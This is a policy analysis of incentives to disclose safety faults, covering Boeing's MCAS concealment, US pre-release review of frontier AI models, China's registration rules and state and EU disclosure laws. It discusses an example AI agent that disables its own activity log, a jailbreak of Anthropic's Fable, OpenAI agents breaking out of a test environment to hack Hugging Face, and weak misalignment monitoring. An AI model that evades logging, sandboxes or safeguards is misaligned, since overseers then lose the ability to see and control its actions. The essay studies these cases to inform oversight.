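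In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS activated in error on two flights, and the pilots could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people. Fortune (2024) notes that the pilots on the first flight did not know the software existed.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training requirements. According to AirInsight, its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA made pilots train in a simulator, or at least $100 million on a hundred planes. Boeing later paid a criminal fine of $243.6 million. If the chance of that fine had been one in five, the expected cost of concealment would have been about $49 million, less than half the discount on a hundred planes. The crashes cost Boeing far more than either amount, but the people who misled the FAA presumably did not expect any crashes.

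According to AIN, Boeing pointed out that other employees had told other FAA officials about the wider speed range. The FAA group that set the training requirements still didn't know. As with Cruise, a duty to inform "the regulator" would have been too vague unless it named the officials who needed the information.

#### Employees acting for the regulator

The criminal case concerned what Boeing told FAA staff, but there was also a problem with work the FAA had delegated to Boeing's own employees. The plane's standard features included an alert to tell pilots when two sensors gave different readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. A House committee found that the alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet and that Boeing had not disclosed this, Business Jet Traveler reports. Boeing decided to delay the repair, and a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA agreed,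 according to the House Transportation Committee Democrats.

The FAA's acting head later wrote that safety rules did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every plane once it was part of the approved design. The committee members saw the delay as a clear failure of accountability, though they did not consider it a safety issue either. The person who could have objected on the FAA's behalf worked for the company that would have had to make the repair.

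The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four. Boeing did not disclose the result, and no rule required it to. The committee called this "inexcusable" and a strong argument for requiring disclosure.

#### The legal outcome

Boeing has paid large sums but has not been convicted. In January 2021, prosecutors charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case in return for more than $2.5 billion, including a fine and $500 million for victims' families. The Department of Justice gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure because the company had not come forward in time. PubKGroup reports that prosecutors did not require an independent compliance monitor because they blamed the concealment on specific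 individuals.

In May 2024, the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In May 2025, the government agreed not to prosecute. Under this new deal, Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

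Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The victims' families asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene, but it refused in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It declined to rehear the case in May 2026, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

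The 2021 agreement did not protect individual employees (Michigan Public, 2021). Prosecutors charged one of the two technical pilots, Mark Forkner, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. Families have also brought civil claims. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports an award to the family of a United Nations engineer.

### Four ways to make silence riskier

Besides adjusting fines, regulators can make concealed faults more likely to be discovered. The tools below all do this, but they address different kinds of failure.

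| Tool | If the company doesn't test | If it withholds results | If it reports late | How the tool can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Helps if staff know that managers skipped a test | Helps if staff have seen the results | Lets staff report before the company does | Staff fear for their careers or don't know enough |
| Outside testers with direct access | Provides tests the company didn't run | May rediscover the fault | Helps if testing comes before the decision | The company supplies a different version or restricts access |
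| Retained test logs | Reveal gaps but don't fill them | Provide the missing results | Show when the company knew | The company tests elsewhere, or nobody reads the logs |
| Personal liability | Can make executives avoid testing | Gives executives a reason to check reports | Gives executives a reason to meet deadlines | Prosecutors can't prove who knew, or junior staff take the blame |

**Whistleblower protection** would let an engineer at the server company tell the regulator about the two bad runs without breaking a confidentiality agreement or losing their job. But if only four people had seen the results, the company could probably guess who had spoken. The law can forbid dismissal, but it can't easily make other companies hire someone known for reporting an employer. Even when many employees know about a problem, as they did at Cruise, a prompt report isn't certain.

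Outside testers can evaluate a model without relying on the company's account of its results, but they need to know which version they are testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could supply one version of a model for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version a unique identifier, which need not reveal how the model works. For some evaluations, testers also need a version without safeguards, to find out what the model can do if someone bypasses them.

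Testers also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions through the developer's systems, the developer could record them and train a later model on them. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this risk was one reason testers tried OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back a fully hidden set.

Outside testers with direct access can still miss a fault. If the server agent switches off its log in 4% of runs, testers have about a 13% chance of never seeing this happen in 50 independent runs, and about a 2% chance in 100. Short tests could miss the fault completely if it appears only during long jobs.

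**Retained test logs** would let the regulator examine the original fifty runs. To stop the company from rewriting the logs later, the law could require it to send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each one on the day of the test. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The regulator would not see the results at first, but it could later demand the file and check that the code still matched.

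A fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a file, but not that the company registered every test. The regulator could compare the list of registered tests with records of computer use, which might reveal a large unregistered evaluation. A short test on an engineer's own machine would be much harder to spot. The logging system also has to be outside the agent's control, since the server agent has already switched off one log.

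**Personal liability** puts pressure on someone who can demand answers from the rest of the company. Kaplow and Shavell show that the threat of prison can encourage offenders to report themselves when a fine large enough to do so would exceed what they own. In their basic model, all offenders report themselves, so nobody goes to prison. But if investigators sometimes make mistakes, the only people punished for silence are innocent, because the guilty have all confessed. Reality won't be that extreme, but the risk of punishing innocent people is a good reason to punish executives for hiding test results and not for misinterpreting them.

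Boeing blamed two low-level employees for misleading the FAA. Britain's requirement that self-driving companies name a responsible individual makes it harder to shift blame this way, if that person is senior enough to stop a launch. Personal liability also needs required tests, or the executive may avoid looking for safety problems.

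## Government review of frontier AI models before release

In June 2026, the US government began deciding who could use some frontier AI models, although Congress had given no federal agency clear power to approve them. Within a month, President Trump had ordered a voluntary review, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and White House officials had asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to register before launch.

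### The executive order

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to build a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides whether a model crosses the threshold.

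The second was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model was covered, then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model. The order sets no minimum time between their access and the public's, and it gives officials no power to refuse a release. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order doesn't require developers to hand over their own test results, although state and EU laws require some disclosure.

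The server company could take part in good faith without telling anyone about its two bad runs. The benchmark measures a model's cybersecurity ability, and an agent that switches off its own log might score too low to be covered. If it were covered, officials would have up to a month to notice the fault themselves, but they could notice it only if they gave the agent the kind of job in which it occurs.

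The NSA director also helps set the threshold that he or she then applies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch errors, and suggests using federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, because they don't depend on developers for money but do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

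### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

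Some details of the White House's AI vetting plan came out after officials met technology companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt cheaper models that anyone can download. Those models are presumably less capable than the best ones. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a check before release matters more for open models than for ones that stay on the developer's servers.

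In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

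Keeping the benchmark's questions secret makes sense, because developers could train on them and attackers might learn from them. Those reasons don't justify secrecy about what happens after a bad result. A company deciding whether to report a fault needs to know whether officials will ask for a fix, delay the release or try to stop it. If the framework covers this, only the companies that have read it can take it into account.

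### The June shutdown

Anthropic first offered a model called Mythos to a small group of organisations in April, warning that it was too good at finding security flaws for general release. On June 9, the company released two new versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations working on cyber defence. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and officials had not objected.

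Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, tested Fable after the release. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

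On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

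#### Two accounts

The government's account of the dispute comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a White House adviser who posted about it that weekend. Fortune (2026) and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarise his posts.

| Point in dispute | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Officials spent hours that morning trying to get the company to pull the model, and its chief executive refused to fix or withdraw it | Officials called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes and would not describe the threat |
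| Seriousness | The jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable | The jailbreak was narrow and revealed minor flaws that were already known |
| Other models | None exceeded the level that Mythos had set | Several public models could find the same flaws |
| Cause of the shutdown | The company put its consumer product ahead of safety | The government misunderstood the finding and followed no transparent process |

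Outside experts who have commented mostly agree with Anthropic about how serious the finding is. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. But officials may have known things that Moussouris didn't, and Anthropic chose whom to show the report.

Anthropic's description became more detailed over time. On June 12, the company mentioned a demonstration that identified a few minor flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on June 30, added that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. If so, the extra detail doesn't make Fable more dangerous than its rivals, but officials would still have wanted it on the first day.

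Both accounts of the warning could be partly true. Anthropic might have heard a demand to take down a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a fault it considered trivial, while officials might have heard a company dismissing a national security warning. The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak was.

#### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Because the letter takes effect immediately, the department doesn't have to consult the public first.

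According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

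It is harder to say whether a person who types a question and reads the answer has received an export, because the user never gets the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

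The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses the argument that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of its technology, because a foreign laboratory could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reasoning is weak, because the regulations already treat some software as not released even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon, and thinks the legal framework is at least plausible.

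A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, but that alone did not settle whether it could impose them again.

#### Restoration in two steps

The Commerce Department first eased its block on June 26, for Mythos 5 only. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. That makes some sense, since a short list of known users is easier to monitor than the whole public.

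Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old ones, the technical case for the shutdown looks weaker, though this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

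Lutnick lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

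Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify them of significant jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. Anthropic would presumably rate Amazon's finding low on that scale. Officials who accepted the scale could still disagree with the rating, but they would have to say which of the four scores was wrong.

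### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

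OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and would keep testing during the preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that officials cleared a broad release after more testing by CAISI and meetings with the company. OpenAI set the public launch for July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

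The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and that the review is therefore voluntary in name only. The timing fits, since the request came less than two weeks after the shutdown. OpenAI may also have thought a short delay was reasonable for a model with strong cyber abilities, or that cooperating would help it shape the framework. But it had just seen a rival lose its main product, so it could hardly have considered the request entirely optional.

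The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It worries mainly that officials acting in secret could favour friends or punish critics, and the Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract. This risk also affects disclosure, because a company that officials dislike has more to fear from giving them evidence of a fault than a company they like with the same fault.

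### What a developer might conclude

What these events teach developers is a matter of inference, and different companies could reasonably draw different lessons.

Officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, after Anthropic already knew, so the shutdown was not a clear case of the government punishing a company for its own report. The episode could even encourage honesty. A developer can't control how a partner will describe a problem, so it might decide to tell officials first, with its own assessment and a plan for a fix.

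It could also make companies warier of outside testers. Amazon tested the model, told the developer and then told the government, which is roughly what a regulator would want. Alex Stamos, a security expert interviewed by Tech Policy Press, said Amazon had done nothing wrong and shares responsibility for the security of the models it hosts. But because of the finding, the developer, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, lost the use of its best products. Herrera and Nolan report that some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". Developers might now let fewer outsiders test their models or ask them to keep their findings confidential, and testers might report problems only to the developer.

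Anthropic's advance notice didn't protect it either. If its source is right, officials knew the release date, raised no objection, and then demanded a withdrawal three days after launch. A developer could reasonably conclude that informing the government earns little credit, although notice that includes evidence about specific weaknesses might earn more.

The response to the fault also looked severe compared with the treatment of other models. If Anthropic's tests are right, rival models that could do the same things stayed on the market. Officials said those models were below the level of Mythos, so they were judging the jailbreak by how powerful the affected model was. That may be sensible, since the same jailbreak matters more in a more dangerous model. But it also gives a developer a reason to avoid showing how capable its model is. Under the voluntary framework, the developer might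 not ask whether its model is covered.

Public accounts of OpenAI's delay mention security concerns but no particular fault, so OpenAI apparently had to wait even without one. When a company has to wait anyway, reporting a fault that it can fix within the waiting period adds almost no delay. A fixed review period might therefore encourage companies to report minor faults they would otherwise keep to themselves. It would do less to encourage reporting of a fault like the server agent's, which nobody can explain and which could extend the wait indefinitely.

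By a rough calculation, the incentive to cooperate could be weak. Suppose a developer counts only days of lost sales and expects a 13-day delay like OpenAI's if it cooperates, or risks a 19-day shutdown like Anthropic's if it doesn't. Cooperating would be better only if the developer thought the chance of a shutdown was above 13 in 19, or about 68%. The true threshold is surely lower, because OpenAI kept some customers during its delay, while all of Anthropic's lost access. Anthropic also didn't know how long the ban would last and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the calculation also assumes that cooperation removes the risk of a later shutdown, which no published rule guarantees.

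Anthropic got Fable back in under three weeks by fixing a specific problem and accepting some continuing duties, which may be the most encouraging part for a developer with something to report. If officials had told the company at the start that a fix would be enough, it might have paused Fable voluntarily.

### China's registration of public AI services

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model or use it internally without registering. A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes most chatbots, has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The company applies through the CAC's provincial office, and the national office makes the final decision.

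The company submits a security assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A technical document from February 2024 sets out the assessment, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
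|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last row matters because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. The test questions cover 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination, and infringement of copyright and privacy. These tests would reveal little about how an autonomous agent behaves. The server agent could answer every question acceptably and still switch off its log in 4% of runs. It would pass even a test for this behavior if the pass mark were 90%.

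In 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that officials were putting their own questions to companies' models, so they don't rely only on the companies' reports. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months. A company that doesn't know why its model failed will probably block more topics than the rules require. It also learns little about which weaknesses it can safely admit.

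The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes each registered service's name, company, location, registration number and registration date. By the end of 2024, it had registered 302 services. It doesn't publish the assessment reports or test scores, so a customer can check that a chatbot is registered but not how well it did on the tests.

Registration is closest to yes-or-no approval because it opens the service to the whole public at once. The company still has duties after registration. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the model from producing it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

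### Early access and staged permits

Giving selected partners a model before wider release resembles the first stage of a staged permit. But the American arrangements for AI lack features of California's robotaxi permits, which also began with limited use.

| Arrangement | Who decides on wider use | On what evidence | What the developer owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the executive order | The developer, with officials helping to choose early partners | A classified benchmark decides coverage, but the order sets no standard for wider release | Nothing in the order |
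| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the shutdown | The Commerce Department | Safeguards it considered adequate, with no published standard | Three commitments, with controls able to return |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI, after government clearance | Testing by CAISI and meetings, with no published standard | No published obligation tied to clearance |
| Robotaxi deployment in California | The state agencies | Miles driven, a safety case and a passenger safety plan | Crash reports and other data, with permits open to restriction or suspension |

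Confusion about who could approve new partners had caused trouble before the shutdown. Anthropic started with 12 launch partners for Mythos in April and added about 40 American software companies in consultation with security agencies. It later gave the government a list of 111 organisations, which officials approved. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. They also report that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The expansion damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. A written rule on who could approve new partners might have prevented the argument.

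The order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the Federation of American Scientists wants the government to publish some. Early access is valuable because a bank that can search its software for flaws months before its rivals can is safer than those rivals. Without criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose a company for its role in protecting the public or for its connections.

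Partner access also provides limited evidence about how a public release would go. The partners are vetted organisations with good reasons to behave, so little can be learned from their use about what criminals would try. They also used Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, so months of trouble-free use would not have shown whether Fable's safeguards could keep the public away from the same abilities. A staged permit could have included an intermediate step to test this, such as releasing Fable to a limited number of ordinary customers while outside researchers tried to break its safeguards.

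Partners could still find many of the problems the developer missed, because they use the model on real systems every day. But the executive order doesn't require them to report what they find to anyone. If a partner's server agent switched off its log, the partner could simply turn the log back on without telling the developer or the government.

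## What frontier AI developers must disclose and what they have disclosed

Some laws require AI developers to report what they know about their models' risks. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the requirements concern catastrophic risks, so a developer can comply and still withhold many adverse findings.

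### Four laws

The state laws share most of their wording, which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act took its final form in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

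The EU applies its strictest rules to models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
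| What the developer publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the day of release | The same | The same | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
| What it sends to officials | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, to the state emergency agency | Its framework and a full model report, normally by release, to the AI Office |
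| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside check | None required | None required | A yearly compliance audit | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |

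All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

None of the state laws creates a licensing system, because no official decides whether a model is safe enough to release. New York's law comes closest in form, because it bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois has a similar rule. But the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model's capabilities or test results, so it is much less detailed than the registry Hadfield proposed. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

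Under the EU law, a developer can release a model without waiting for approval of its model report, so this law isn't a licence either. But the European Commission can demand more information, test a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. This is the release followed by surveillance described earlier, with a regulator that gets the first evidence on time.

### What a developer could leave out

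Under SB 53, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are death or injury that follows a theft of the model's weights, and death or injury that follows a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

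If the server agent runs on a frontier model, switching off the activity log is closest to the fourth kind of incident. The fifty runs tested ordinary maintenance, so the exception for deliberate provocation wouldn't apply. But the company could argue, perhaps sincerely, that the agent hadn't deceived anyone, or that losing a log in two runs didn't make a billion-dollar disaster materially more likely. The company makes the first judgment, just as a device maker does when it decides a software change is minor, and officials may never hear about the runs.

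The report on the new model might not mention them either. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but no state law lists the tests it must run. The developer also can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If the company cited complete activity logs as a safeguard against catastrophe, the two runs could make that statement illegal unless it was made reasonably and in good faith, so it would be safer for the company not to mention logs.

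Developers have less room to delay reporting in New York and Illinois than in California. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still investigating could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, although the company still judges when it has reached that point.

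State fines are small for the companies that would pay them. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in about 18 hours. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, 600 times California's. State fines could still matter if they led to bad publicity or lawsuits, or if prosecutors counted many violations.

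California and Illinois also protect employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The new protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer who saw the log disappear might not qualify unless the job included that work. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but it would help less if the company could plausibly argue that it had broken no rule.

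#### The Illinois audit

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The developer must also let the auditor see unredacted versions of what it publishes.

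The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law's rules on frameworks and model reports, including whether it did what its own framework promised. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass. The audit requirement doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but can redact the public copy. The state also gets a redacted copy, so the auditor could see evidence that state officials never do.

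### California's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies know the most about their models, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call this a critical first step but say that California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

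After a year, the public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, or whether any reportable incidents went unreported. The law exempts these reports and the summaries about internal use from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must start producing anonymised summaries of incidents in January 2027. Secrecy may make companies more willing to report, and publishing some reports could help attackers.

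Opinions differ on whether disclosure is enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intentions". It notes that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited some deployments and required audits.

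#### Late documents and transparency scores

Before SB 53, developers could publish safety documents late, or not at all, without breaking any state law on frontier AI. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. A large developer that is equally late with a report on a frontier model now risks a fine in California.

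The law also makes a company's own framework binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less in it and to word it loosely. *Fortune* reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that its framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

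Transparency scores were falling before SB 53 took effect. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published that December, gave companies an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect new criteria and a different set of companies. The index also covers subjects such as training data and customer use, so a company could score well and still hide a dangerous test result. These scores are too early to show whether the law helped.

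#### An attack below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is consistent with the law's definitions, under which a break-in at another company isn't reportable on its own unless it injures someone, does catastrophic damage or involves the model deceiving its own developer.

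OpenAI soon asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, connects the request to the attack. OpenAI may have wanted clearer rules, or rules that would also bind its rivals.

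State officials then used other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued in November, arguing that weak safeguards had led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

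Bonta's complaint is about poor security, but because OpenAI had published its own account of the attack, other developers could wrongly conclude that candour invites legal action. Hugging Face could have disclosed the attack even if OpenAI had not. A developer has more to gain from silence than OpenAI did if no outsider has noticed its fault.

California has since moved towards requiring more. Two new laws set standards for AI auditors but don't require any developer to hire one (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November, state officials recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature would presumably have to turn these recommendations into law.

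### Three disclosures in 2026

#### Anthropic's withheld examples

Anthropic judged in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR published a review of that claim on October 20 and agreed with it as a best guess, but attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also said the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

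Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic already had the examples, so METR's contribution was to judge what they implied. Someone who read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if everything in the report was true.

No state law then in force required Anthropic to let METR see this material. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require it to involve any. The law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if the developer describes and justifies them where it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. Anthropic was therefore acting mostly voluntarily when it let a critic see unflattering evidence and publish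 an unflattering conclusion, though the public still couldn't check the evidence.

#### OpenAI's 19 cases

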